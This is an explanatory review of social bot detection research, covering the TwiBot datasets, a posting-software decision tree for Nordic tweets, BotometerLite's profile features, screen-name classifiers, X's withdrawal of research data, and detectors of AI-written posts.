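*TwiBot-20* and *TwiBot-22* avoid the main weakness of cresci-2017 because their bots and humans came from the same search, so how researchers found an account reveals much less about its label. For both datasets, the researchers started from chosen accounts, moved outwards through follower and following links, and then decided which accounts were bots. The search for *TwiBot-22* started from the account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and reached a million users in early 2022.

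*TwiBot-22* also rebuilt 35 existing detectors and ran them on nine datasets. One detector runs an account's tweets and profile description through RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and uses the output to classify the account. Its accuracy drops sharply on the newer datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the RoBERTa classifier | Accuracy of always naming the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 97.2% | about 76% |
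| TwiBot-20 | 75.5% | about 56% |
| TwiBot-22 | 72.1% | about 71% |

The text classifier's accuracy on *TwiBot-22*, the last figure in the right-hand column, is only about one percentage point higher than it would have scored by always answering "human". Bots make up 14% of the dataset's users, but the test accounts must have had a higher share. One detector that flagged almost nobody was right only 70.6% of the time, and the scores of another that flagged nearly everybody also imply that about 29% of the test accounts were bots. If the share had been 14%, always answering "human" would have scored 86%, better than any of the 35 detectors. The text classifier's F1 score of 20.5% implies that it caught roughly one bot in eight.

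The team trained the RoBERTa classifier separately on each dataset, so the table compares how hard the datasets are, not how well a classifier trained on one works on another. The drop fits the suspicion that separate sources made cresci-2017 easy, but the newer datasets also contain more varied bots and some wrong labels. Wrong labels would lower even a perfect detector's score. In *TwiBot-22* the labels matched expert judgement on 90.5% of a test sample, and the team gives 80% as the standard for *TwiBot-20*.

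The team's version of Kudugunta and Ferrara's method scored 88.3% on cresci-2017, but 59.6% on *TwiBot-20* and 65.9% on *TwiBot-22*. This version used features alone, and the team reports scores for it even on five datasets that contain no tweets, so the lower scores cannot be those of the 2018 network, which classified tweets by their text.

Every test of generalisation described here classifies whole accounts, so none of them measures how far the tweet-level network's 96% would fall on new data. There is no obvious reason to expect a smaller drop than for account-level classifiers, since the network has less evidence to work with and learned from the same campaigns.

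Performance on one dataset is also a poor guide to which detector will transfer best. *TwiBot-22* identified ten communities in its data, trained detectors on one at a time and tested them across all ten. A detector that uses the network of followers beat the LOBO classifier by 3.8 percentage points in the ordinary test, but did 2.55 points worse than LOBO on average across the communities.

### A 2026 attempt to remove the dataset's signature

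In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. Fox8-23 is a set of Twitter accounts collected in 2023, whose bots were identified by posts revealing that a language model had written them.

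A RoBERTa classifier trained on the older accounts' posts correctly classified only 52.7% of the accounts in *TwiBot-20*, which is worse than calling every account a bot. The *TwiBot-22* team's version, trained on *TwiBot-20* itself, had reached 75.5%. The two programs differ in detail, but most of the gap is probably due to testing the first one on unfamiliar data. The same classifier reached 89.4% on Fox8-23, so it would have looked either useless or fairly good depending on which of the two datasets a researcher chose.

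General-purpose language models did not reliably detect bots when simply asked to. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57.4% on TwiBot-20 and 80.0% on Fox8-23, and the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored 47.5% and 39.5%.

Qiao and colleagues' method first turns each profile into a standard written description, because datasets record different fields. A language model then summarises the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. Finally, a small language model learns to classify accounts from these texts. During training, a second program predicts which dataset each account came from, and the training penalises the small model for any information that makes this prediction easier. The training also makes the model's representations of bots from different datasets more similar, and does the same for humans. These measures discourage the kind of shortcut that the earthquake rule exposed.

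The method reached 79.8% on *TwiBot-20* and 96.4% on Fox8-23. Without the guessing program and the pulling together, it still reached 77.1% and 93.7%, so most of its advantage over the RoBERTa classifier came from other parts of the design. Summaries worked better than the raw posts, which are noisy, but a summary needs a history of posts, so this part of the method doesn't help with a single tweet. A version that used only profiles did equally well on *TwiBot-20* but reached only 90.5% on Fox8-23.

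### The dataset creators' reply

Several of the researchers who made cresci-2017 answered their critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), written with two developers of the account-scoring tool Botometer. They accept more of the criticism than the paper's tone suggests, agreeing that supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples, generalise poorly and saying that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem". They dispute how Hays and colleagues tested the detectors and their explanation for the poor generalisation.

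According to the reply, the short decision trees exploit information leakage, in this case signals such as verified status that reflect how somebody collected or labelled the accounts, so it is unfair to compare them with detectors built for general use. But Hays and colleagues say that they do not propose the trees as useful detectors. They use them to find out what information a dataset leaks. If a tree with one question can exploit a leak, a neural network trained on the same accounts can too, and that will be much harder to notice. The earthquake rule fits the reply's description of leakage, in which a detector benefits from knowing how the accounts were collected.

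Cresci and colleagues also argue that biased datasets are nobody's fault. A botnet's operator gives its accounts a common purpose and habits, so any sample of them will look peculiar. And nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, because operators try to keep their botnets hidden. This is a good argument about bots, but it does not explain the earthquake rule, because the peculiar accounts there are the humans, whose shared habit came from the way the researchers found them. Even if nobody can sample all bots, researchers can look for humans and bots in the same place, as the TwiBot crawls did. Cresci and colleagues could have done this by adding the candidate's human supporters.

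The complaint that Hays and colleagues left out earlier research is weak, because they cite several of the studies named as missing in the reply and present their leave-one-out test as building on *LOBO*. The complaint about old data is fairer. Their datasets date from 2011 to 2020, so the tests are limited evidence about bots today. The age of the data matters less for the 2018 network, which was trained on accounts from the same period.

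The best objection in the reply is that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors but drew conclusions about bot detection in general. Unsupervised detectors, which need no labels and look for suspicious similarities within groups of accounts, may cope better with new botnets. That defence does not extend to a classifier like the 2018 network, which learned from labelled tweets and judges a single tweet, with no group to compare.

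## Recognising automated tweets by the software that posted them

Linguists who study how people write on Twitter need to remove weather forecasts and other automated text, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In *Towards a language independent Twitter bot detector* (2019), Lundberg and colleagues describe a classifier that does this for the Nordic Tweet Stream, a collection of tweets from the five Nordic countries. They wanted to discard tweets rather than accounts, so they labelled each tweet individually instead of giving it its account's label, as cresci-2017 does. They also ignored the wording, since the stream contains nearly 70 languages.

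### Labels for individual tweets

A tweet is labelled automated if a program wrote any of it. The fitness app's tweet about a walk therefore counts as automated, but "New year perfect photo frame!!", posted through a photo app, does not, because the user typed it.

Lundberg and colleagues drew three random samples of 5,000 tweets. The English and Swedish ones date from January 2017 and the Finnish ones from April 2018. Every tweet carried a location, which only about 1–5% of tweets do, according to estimates cited in the group's 2018 paper. The annotators had more evidence than the classifier because they could look at the account's other tweets. They labelled 22.5% of the English tweets, 6.4% of the Swedish and 11.4% of the Finnish as automated.

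### What the posting software reveals

The paper counts ten properties but lists only nine. Six describe the message:

- whether it is a reply
- whether it is a retweet
- hashtags divided by words
- links divided by words
- mentions divided by words
- the type of software that posted it

The other three describe the account: tweets per day since it was created, likes given per day, and followers as a share of followers plus accounts followed.

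The posting software is the strongest signal. Each tweet's record used to include the name of the program that posted it, such as "Twitter for iPhone". Lundberg and colleagues sorted the 150 most common names into five types by hand and labelled the rest unknown. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of the software's tweets that were automated, and the figure in brackets is its percentage of all tweets.

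| Posting software | Swedish | Finnish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Twitter for iPhone or Android) | 0.1 (65) | 3.3 (62) | 0.01 (51) |
| Web or desktop | 6.3 (21) | 7.5 (23) | 0.4 (19) |
| Other apps (Instagram, Tumblr) | 9.6 (2.7) | 18 (2.1) | 10 (8.2) |
| Management tools (Hootsuite, TweetDeck) | 40.4 (6.6) | 29 (5.4) | 52 (0.3) |
| Bot software (Trendsmap Alerting) | 93.5 (0.7) | 96 (3.5) | 99.9 (21) |
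| Unknown | 49.4 (2.5) | 74 (3.1) | 77 (0.001) |

Two of the English figures cannot be right as printed. The sample has about 2,550 phone tweets, so 0.01% of them would be a quarter of a tweet. That figure may be a fraction that should read 1%. The 0.001% for unknown software would be a twentieth of a tweet. Despite these errors, the pattern still holds that tweets from bot software are almost always automated and tweets from phone apps almost never are.

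The share of automated tweets that this signal can catch varies by language. Multiplying the two figures in each cell shows that bot software posted about 93% of the automated tweets in English, but only 30% in Finnish and 10% in Swedish. Many of the Swedish ones came from management tools, which companies and organisations use to promote news from their own websites. People also write tweets in those tools, so the tool's name is not enough to tell whether a tweet was automated.

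### Two tweets in the decision tree

Lundberg and colleagues trained decision trees, in which each question is chosen to reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. A group that is half automated and half human has an entropy of 1 bit, and a group of only one kind has 0. Suppose a question splits five automated and five human tweets into one group of four automated tweets and another of one automated and five human tweets. The average entropy, weighted by group size, falls from 1 bit to about 0.39.

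The most successful tree was heavily pruned, with 39 nodes, and is small enough to print in full. Its first split uses profile metadata rather than the tweet itself. If the account has given more than 0.068 likes a day, or about one every 15 days, the tree classifies the tweet as human.

For accounts that give fewer likes, the tree next checks whether they post more than 10.4 tweets a day. If they do not, it classifies their retweets as human, along with tweets that have no link or have at least 20 words per link. It uses the posting software only to classify the remaining tweets.

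| Posting software | Over 10.4 tweets a day | Up to 10.4 a day, original tweet with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Human | Human |
| Web or desktop | Human | Human, except some tweets that mention other users |
| Other apps | Human | Human |
| Management tools | Automated if links exceed 5.2% of words or the account posts over 42.7 tweets a day | Automated if links exceed 11% of words |
| Bot software | Automated | Automated |
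| Unknown | Automated | Automated if the account posts over 0.37 tweets a day or has few followers for the number it follows |

The invented ferry account from earlier has given no likes and posts 72 tweets a day, so its tweet goes to the middle column. "FerryFeed" would not be among the 150 common names, so it counts as unknown software, and the tree correctly classifies the tweet as automated. The tree would also classify the tweet as automated if the researchers had listed FerryFeed as bot software.

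The tree does worse on the fitness app's tweet, "I was out walking 8.02 km", which the paper gives as an example of an automated tweet. If the account's owner has liked 300 posts in 1,000 days, or 0.3 a day, the tree classifies the tweet as human at the first split. It would also classify the tweet as human if the owner had never liked anything and the fitness app counted among the "other apps". The tree mostly finds accounts that behave like bots, even though the labels describe individual tweets.

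The tree can also miss bots that tweet infrequently. The 2018 paper gives the example of a weather bot that posts wind, pressure and temperature every hour, without a link. This bot tweets 24 times a day, so the tree would detect it if it used bot software. If the same bot posted every three hours, its rate would fall below 10.4 tweets a day, and the tree would classify its tweets as human without considering the software.

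### The test on English

To find out whether the method works in a new language, Lundberg and colleagues trained three models on the 10,000 Swedish and Finnish tweets and tested them on the 5,000 English ones. The figures for Swedish and Finnish come from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing.

| Model | Error, Swedish and Finnish | Recall, Swedish and Finnish | Error, English | Precision, English | Recall, English |
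|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.73% | 0.716 | 2.84% | 0.992 | 0.882 |
| Larger tree | 4.35% | 0.674 | 3.98% | 0.936 | 0.884 |
| Pruned tree | 5.23% | 0.490 | 1.84% | 0.998 | 0.920 |

The printed breakdown of the pruned tree's errors appears to have its row and column labels swapped. As labelled, it shows 2 misses and 90 false alarms, but a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.920 require the reverse, with 1,041 automated tweets caught, 90 missed and 2 human tweets wrongly flagged. This reading also gives 1,131 automated tweets, or 22.6% of the sample, close to the 22.5% reported elsewhere in the paper. The tree therefore wrongly flagged only 2 of 3,869 human tweets, which implies a very high likelihood ratio.

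The pruned tree had been the worst of the three models on the training languages. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the larger models had learned peculiarities of Swedish and Finnish, which is plausible. But anyone choosing a model before seeing the English results would have picked the random forest and got an error of 2.84%.

English was also an easy test. Going by the rounded percentages, a rule that flagged all tweets from bot software and no others would have made about one false alarm and missed roughly 80 automated tweets, which is about as good as the tree. The test therefore shows mainly that a list of bot programs remains useful in another language. The researchers had probably sorted the common English programs too, because almost no English tweets fell into the unknown type, compared with 2.5% of the Swedish and 3.1% of the Finnish. If so, the list was not tested on a new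 language either.

The paper also says that training on two languages worked better than training on one, but its own figures contradict this. On the English tweets, a random forest trained only on Finnish had an error of 1.72%, a lower error than the forest trained on both languages and slightly lower than the pruned tree. Lundberg was more cautious in Linnaeus University's *New application can detect bot posts on Twitter in any language*, where he said the method needed training and testing in more languages before it could be considered reliable.

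### Finnish newspapers that posted by hand

Finnish was the hardest language even when each classifier was trained and tested on the same language. Recall was 0.701 for Finnish, 0.767 for Swedish and 0.973 for English.

Lundberg and colleagues attribute this to how newspapers promoted their articles. Swedish papers often used management tools, while staff at many Finnish papers seemed to post by hand from a phone or the Twitter website. Those two sources accounted for about a third of the automated Finnish tweets and about a fifth of the Swedish ones.

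The annotators were judging the wording of a tweet, so they could call it automated even if an employee posted it. A website's share button, for example, can fill in a headline without the employee typing a word. The paper does not report whether that happened here. If so, the label based on posting software differs slightly from the annotators' label, because it depends on the program that sent the tweet, which may not be the one that supplied the text.

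### How the posting software disappeared

Twitter once showed everyone which software had posted a tweet. 9to5Mac's *Twitter is bringing back its popular tweet client label on iOS* (2018) quotes Twitter's help page, which advised readers who did not recognise a program to learn more before deciding how far to trust the tweet.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and announced the following month that it would drop the label, which he called a "waste of screen space & compute", as Newsweek reported. The label disappeared from tweets in mid-December. Musk posted "Hallelujah!!" on 18 December, a post reproduced in Republic World's *Here's why Twitter users won't get to know if tweet was made*. One user pointed out that Twitter's programming interface (API) still supplied the information, but Twitter removed the field from the API on 20 December 2022. The API's changelog records no reversal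 through June 2025.

X's current documents are not entirely consistent about the field that names the posting software. The table of post fields in X's data dictionary omits it, while the technical specification in X's *Get Users Me* still lists it but marks it as deprecated, meaning that developers should no longer rely on it. Researchers are also not permitted to collect the label by automatically copying X's web pages. X threatens permanent suspension for doing so, and the pages no longer show the label.

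X's newer "About this account" panel restores a little of the information. According to Engadget's *X rolls out 'About this account' feature that displays a profile's country*, the panel shows, among other things, whether an account connects through the web or a particular app store. Because this information applies to the whole account rather than to individual tweets, it could not separate a fitness app's message from the account owner's other posts.

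### What a missing or false label does

The method still works on tweets that researchers saved with the field before December 2022. For newer tweets, one could treat all software as unknown, but the tree would then wrongly label many more tweets as automated, including those people post from their phones. It learned to treat unknown software as a sign of automation because roughly half to three quarters of the tweets from rare programs were automated.

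Someone who tweets 12 times a day from an iPhone and almost never likes anything would be reclassified from human to automated. So would someone who rarely likes posts, tweets once a day and shares a link with a short comment. Anyone who gives more than about two likes a month would still be classified as human at the first question, and X still provides an account's total likes. But Lundberg and colleagues do not report how many human tweets came from accounts below that threshold, so the number of new false alarms is unknown.

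Retraining the tree without the posting software would be more sensible. No such test was published, and the classifier would then rely heavily on the account's profile.

The tree classifies every tweet labelled as coming from a phone as human, so a bot could evade it by forging that label or by operating Twitter's real phone app. This matters little for weather bots, which have no reason to hide, but it makes the tree a poor defence against a deceptive operator. A bot could evade the tree more easily by liking one tweet every two weeks. It would then average 0.071 likes a day, and the tree would classify all its tweets as human, whatever software it used.

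## Scoring accounts from the profile attached to each tweet

The decision tree for Nordic tweets first checks how often the author likes other people's posts, and only later considers the tweet itself. A program called BotometerLite scores an account using only the profile that Twitter attached to every tweet, so one collected tweet was enough, whatever its text. Its developers already had a more thorough classifier, Botometer, but it was too slow for large collections.

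### How Botometer scored an account

Researchers at Indiana University and the University of Southern California launched Botometer in 2014 as "Bot or Not". As Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) explain in *Botometer 101*, the program downloaded an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mentioned the account. From these it calculated more than 1,000 features describing the account's profile, the accounts it follows, its network of interactions, and the timing, language and sentiment of its posts.

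Early versions passed all the features to one random forest. Version 4, released in September 2020, uses several forests, one specialising in humans and one in each type of bot. Yang and colleagues explain in *Social Bots* that this is because human accounts behave much alike, whereas each type of bot is recognisable by different features. For example, adjective use helps to identify older spambots, while fake followers stand out because they follow many accounts but have few followers.

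Botometer bases the final score on the most confident forest. Suppose the forest specialising in humans gives an account a bot score of 0.1, which amounts to 0.9 in favour of "human", and the forest specialising in fake followers gives it 0.8. Because 0.9 is higher than 0.8, Botometer rescales the 0.1 to produce the final score. Version 4 had an AUC of 0.99 on accounts from the same datasets as its training accounts.

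The delay came from Twitter's request limits rather than the calculations. With one access key, Botometer could check at most 43,200 accounts a day, so a million accounts took more than three weeks. *Its All in a Name* (Beskow and Carley, 2018) estimates how long it takes to collect and process data for 250 accounts. A profile and one tweet for each account take about 1.9 seconds, adding the accounts' own histories takes 3.7 minutes, and adding the histories of connected accounts takes 20 hours.

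### Twenty numbers from one profile

Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) describe the faster method in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*. It required no downloads beyond the tweets already collected. An ordinary desktop computer could score almost 900 million records a day, at a time when Twitter users were posting about 500 million public tweets daily. The method also works on old archives, because each saved record includes the profile as it was at the time of collection.

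The table shows all 20 features for the invented ferry account from earlier. The account's screen name is HarbourFerry24, its display name is "Harbour Ferry News", and it is on 12 public lists.

| Features | Ferry account |
|---|---|
| Tweets; followers; accounts followed; likes given; public lists | 28,800; 310; 0; 0; 12 |
| The same five counts per hour of the account's age | 3; 0.032; 0; 0; 0.00125 |
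| Followers divided by accounts followed | 310 |
| Default theme; background image; verified | Yes; yes; no |
| Screen name: length; digits | 14; 2 |
| Display name: length; digits | 18; 0 |
| Length of description | 47 |
| Likelihood of the screen name | Depends on its 13 pairs of neighbouring characters |

The hourly rates divide each count by the account's age, 9,600 hours. The account follows nobody, so the program divides its follower count by 1 instead of 0. The classifier doesn't use age itself as a feature. Yang and colleagues found that including it made the classifier less accurate, and they think the ages reflect when researchers collected each dataset.

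The last feature is meant to catch random names such as "gG6RKc6QBqOLKyU". Screen names can use 63 different characters, which form 3,969 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues based each pair's likelihood on how common it was in more than 2 million real names. A name's likelihood is the geometric mean of the likelihoods of its pairs. If a short name has three pairs with likelihoods of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, the mean is the cube root of their product, or 0.002. Random names contain many rare pairs, so they score lower.

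Yang and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among its inputs, to find out how the features affect the score. Giving many likes, having many followers and having far more followers than accounts followed all made an account look more human. Following many accounts and having a long screen name made it look more like a bot. The ferry account's lack of likes therefore makes it look more like a bot, but its follower-to-following ratio of 310 makes it look more human. The effect of one feature depends on the others, so only the trained forest can combine them into a score.

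BotometerLite uses the length of the description but not its words, so the ferry account's statement that it is automated has no effect. Substituting the false "nurse" description from the earlier example would change the length from 47 to 33 and leave the other 19 numbers unchanged.

### Choosing the training data

Yang and colleagues trained random forests on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. Some AUCs fell below 0.5, meaning that a forest tended to rank the test dataset's humans as more bot-like than its bots. Combining datasets with contradictory patterns could make a classifier worse, so the researchers looked for the best subset of the eight datasets behind Botometer's third version.

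Eight datasets can form 255 combinations, but eight of those contain only bots or only humans. Yang and colleagues trained a forest on each of the remaining 247 and ranked the forests on six tests:

- AUC on four datasets kept out of training (four separate tests)
- AUC in cross-validation on the forest's own training data
- agreement with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts

The researchers wanted a classifier that did well on every test, so they multiplied each forest's six ranks and chose the forest with the smallest product. But a forest can have the smallest product and still do badly on one test. A forest that ranked first five times and last, at 247th, once would have a product of 247, while one that ranked tenth every time would have a product of a million. Adding the ranks would have favoured the more consistent forest, with a sum of 60 against 252.

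The winner used five of the eight datasets and only about 27% of their accounts. Cresci-2017 supplied 88% of its bots, and a collection of celebrities supplied 56% of its humans. A classifier trained on so many celebrities could easily learn that a large following is a sign of a human, which is a poor way to recognize ordinary people.

### How it did on unfamiliar accounts

The table compares the winning model with Botometer version 3 and with a random forest trained on all eight datasets. The first dataset combines self-declared bots with accounts that Twitter had verified.

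| Test (AUC) | Botometer | Selected data | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| botwiki-verified | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Selecting the data helped on every test, and on most of them 20 profile features did at least as well as Botometer's thousand features. The researchers also used the four held-out datasets to help choose the winning model from 247 candidates, so its AUCs on those datasets are probably a little too high. The AUC of 0.99 on botwiki-verified may also be partly due to the celebrities in the training data, because celebrities and verified accounts both tend to have large followings. The researchers set the "verified" feature to false for those accounts, which removed the most obvious clue.

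The gap between familiar and unfamiliar accounts is clearer in precision and recall. In cross-validation, the classifier caught 93% of bots with a precision of 94%. On the held-out datasets, it caught 68% with a precision of 88%, but only after the researchers lowered the cut-off from 0.48 to 0.32. Anyone using it on a new topic would need some labelled accounts to set the cut-off.

Profiles do help identify bots in the two hardest datasets. Random forests trained and tested on a single dataset had an AUC of 0.84 on gilani-2017 and 0.87 on rtbust-2019. The useful signals in these datasets evidently differ from those in BotometerLite's training data.

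In *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods*, Antenore, Camacho-Rodríguez and Panizzi (2021) rebuilt the method without the background-image feature, which Twitter no longer supplied. They tried eight types of classifier and added two test datasets. They too used the test datasets to select their classifier, but they added the ranks instead of multiplying them.

| Test dataset | AUC, profile only | AUC, Botometer v3 | Recall, profile only | False positive rate, profile only |
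|---|---|---|---|---|
| botwiki-verified | 0.99 | 0.92 | 86% | 0.5% |
| midterm-2018 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 78% | 4% |
| kaiser | 0.94 | 0.83 | 81% | 5% |
| stock-2018 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 29% | 27% |
| gilani-2017 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 17% | 6% |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 13% | 7% |

The profile-only classifier again did well where many of the humans were prominent, this time on the kaiser dataset, whose humans are politicians. On gilani-2017 and rtbust-2019 it wrongly flagged few humans but missed more than four in five bots. On stock-2018 it flagged almost the same share of humans as of bots, so a flag there was almost no evidence that an account was a bot.

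The *TwiBot-22* team also rebuilt the method and retrained it on each dataset in their tests. The retrained version was 81.6% accurate on TwiBot-20. Botometer was 53.1% accurate, but it had not been trained on that dataset. Verified status alone is about as accurate on TwiBot-20 as the retrained version, so the other 19 features may have added nothing there. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer themselves recommend the full Botometer wherever request limits allow, because it analyses more data.

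### Judging an account by its name alone

Beskow and Carley used even less information, the screen name alone. They had noticed that many accounts in two harassment campaigns, one against a research group at the Atlantic Council and one against journalists in Yemen, had names made of 15 random letters and digits. They trained a classifier on 200,000 ordinary screen names and 200,000 random strings, using pairs of characters, the mix of capital and lowercase letters, and entropy, which here measures how evenly a name's characters are distributed. The classifier told random names from ordinary ones with 99.6% accuracy.

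That figure measures how well the program distinguishes random strings from ordinary names, not bots from humans. To find bots, Beskow and Carley applied it to 433 million tweets and kept only names with exactly 15 characters, including an uppercase letter, a lowercase letter and a digit. This left 1.7 million accounts, which had posted about 1.8% of the tweets. Only about 1% of a sample of 1,000 of these names contained recognisable words or acronyms.

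They then inspected 100 of the accounts by hand. Five were suspended, eight no longer existed, and they judged the other 87 to be automated. This suggests that a random-looking name is strong evidence of automation, but the check was not blind, because the researchers already knew that every account had one. They also had little to judge many of the accounts by, since half of the 1.7 million had posted 54 tweets or fewer.

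*TwiBot-22* adapted the method, under the name NameBot, to classify any account as a bot or a human. On TwiBot-20 its accuracy was 59.1%, barely above the 56% it would have scored by calling every account a bot. NameBot did somewhat better on rtbust-2019, with 63.2% against 51%, so names can contain a little information even when they aren't random. But most bots in these datasets evidently have names that a person might choose. The fall from 99.6% to 59.1% is mainly due to the change to a different and much harder task. Beskow and Carley intended the method for narrower use, as one tool among several and as an easy way to collect bots for training other classifiers.

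### What a profile snapshot misses

Averages over an account's lifetime can hide a sudden change. Suppose someone has posted 9,000 tweets in 3,000 days, or three a day, when a thief takes over the account and posts 200 adverts in 24 hours. The average rises only to 3.07 a day, and the followers, likes and account age behind the other features still reflect the real owner's behaviour. An old account hides a buyer's activity in the same way. Comparing two profile records saved a day apart would reveal the 200 new tweets, but BotometerLite scores each record separately.

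Conversely, a new user can look like a bot. A woman who joined two days ago might follow 60 accounts, have two followers, have liked nothing and still use the default theme. She has followed 1.25 accounts an hour since joining and follows 30 times as many accounts as follow her, both of which suggest a bot. After a year of ordinary use, her profile would look quite different. Examining her past tweets as well won't help much until she has posted more, because the full Botometer also struggles with accounts that have posted little.

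A single profile also cannot show that several accounts are acting together. Researchers identified the bots in stock-2018 by their similar posting histories, which explains the poor result there. Antenore and colleagues got an AUC of 0.92 on the same dataset using three numbers based on each account's history. They converted up to 3,200 of an account's posts into a string, with different letters for tweets, replies and retweets, and measured how much a compression program could shrink it. Repetitive posting produces a string that compresses well, but measuring this requires downloading each account's history, which BotometerLite was designed to avoid.

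### Botometer and access to X since 2023

Botometer can no longer check an account as it is today. X ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, which forced many research projects to stop. In June 2024, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) announced a replacement, Botometer X, in the documentation for its *botometer* software. Botometer X provides stored scores, calculated with BotometerLite from data collected before June 2023. Each score is based on an old profile, without any analysis of the account's posts, and accounts opened since June 2023 have no score.

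The underlying classifier is still usable. According to Indiana University's catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, the service can also calculate new scores from data that the user supplies. That data is harder to get now because X no longer includes the author's profile with a tweet by default. The "verified" feature has also changed meaning because X now sells the badge to subscribers. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* page lists two related tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, as unavailable.

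Access may improve in Europe. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, and the European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking the act. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). They cover transparency and researchers' access to data, and X has six months to carry them out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

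That gives X until January 2027. The fine is still in dispute, and the US government has said it will join the case to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Bot detection depends heavily on whether researchers can again download profiles by the million, as BotometerLite requires, or only small samples.

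## Detecting AI-written posts from one message and from twenty

BotometerLite scores an account from its profile and ignores what the account writes. Trokhymovych and colleagues instead use detectors that estimate from a message's text alone whether a language model wrote it, which is useful now that platforms release so little data about accounts. Averaging the scores of an account's messages gives a score for the account, so the study can show how much the same detector gains from having 20 messages instead of one.

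### Human messages and their AI-written counterparts

The human messages come from 20 Reddit forums and 16 Telegram chats and cover 17 languages. The Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, before language models could write convincing posts. The Telegram messages run up to April 2025, and Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that some may be automated.

A language model then imitated each user by writing a message to replace the real one. It received the discussion and a short description of the user, and in one version of the experiment it also received some of the user's earlier conversations. The researchers used two models, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 235 billion. After discarding faulty results, they had 263,594 pairs, based on 73,521 human messages by 6,326 users.

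The pairing removes the main weakness of cresci-2017, whose humans and bots came from different sources. Both messages in a pair belong to the same discussion, are in the same language and have roughly the same length. No user's messages appeared in both the training and test sets.

The data still contains shortcuts that a detector could learn. For example, the rate of links was 4.2% in the real messages and 0.6% in the generated ones, so a detector could treat a link as a sign of a human author. That rule would work badly on bots that promote websites.

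### Measuring regularity and learning from examples

Some detectors need no training examples because they measure statistical regularity. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Fast-DetectGPT uses a language model to compare the probability of a text with the probabilities of altered versions. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models. GECScore has a language model correct a text's grammar and measures how much the text changes. AI-written text usually changes less because it contains fewer mistakes.

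These measurements are unreliable for short posts. In an eight-word message, one unusual place name can outweigh all the other words. According to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), the scores of human texts vary more as the texts get shorter. A cut-off chosen on long passages can therefore flag far more human writing than intended.

Other detectors learn from labelled examples. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained four on their pairs. One uses a list of linguistic features, and the other three adapt the small language models mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and Gemma 3. For comparison, the researchers tested two detectors trained on other data. The first, OSM-Det, comes from *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), which used it to track AI-written posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit. The second is a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained on *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024), a collection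 of 472,097 social media texts. Most of its AI-written texts are rephrased versions of real posts.

The table gives AUCs. Fox8-23 was not part of any detector's training data.

| Detector | One message, new dataset | One message, Fox8-23 | Whole account, Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
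| OSM-Det | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| XLM-RoBERTa trained on *MultiSocial* | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Linguistic features, trained on the pairs | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| mBERT, trained on the pairs | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3, trained on the pairs | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the pairs | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

The best AUC for a single message falls from 0.969 on the new dataset to 0.722 on the real bots in Fox8-23. Detectors trained on other datasets drop further. XLM-RoBERTa trained on *MultiSocial* fell from 0.974 on its own test data to 0.582 on Fox8-23, and OSM-Det fell from 0.999 to 0.620. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that imitating real users produces better training data than rephrasing their posts. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their languages and generating models.

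Part of the fall may come from the labels in Fox8-23, which count every tweet by a bot as AI-written. According to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, 38% of an average bot's tweets were retweets or quotes, which repeat other people's words. If the test included those tweets and they scored like human ones, an overall AUC of 0.72 would mean roughly 0.85 on the bots' other tweets.

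### Length, model size and context

The next table shows how conditions affected the AUC for a single message in the new dataset. It compares the best trained detector with one that measures regularity.

| Condition | XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the pairs | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 characters | 0.920 | 0.615 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.976 | 0.671 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.990 | 0.780 |
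| Written by the smaller model | 0.978 | 0.727 |
| Written by the larger model | 0.961 | 0.607 |
| Written without the user's earlier conversations | 0.986 | 0.681 |
| Written with them | 0.953 | 0.650 |

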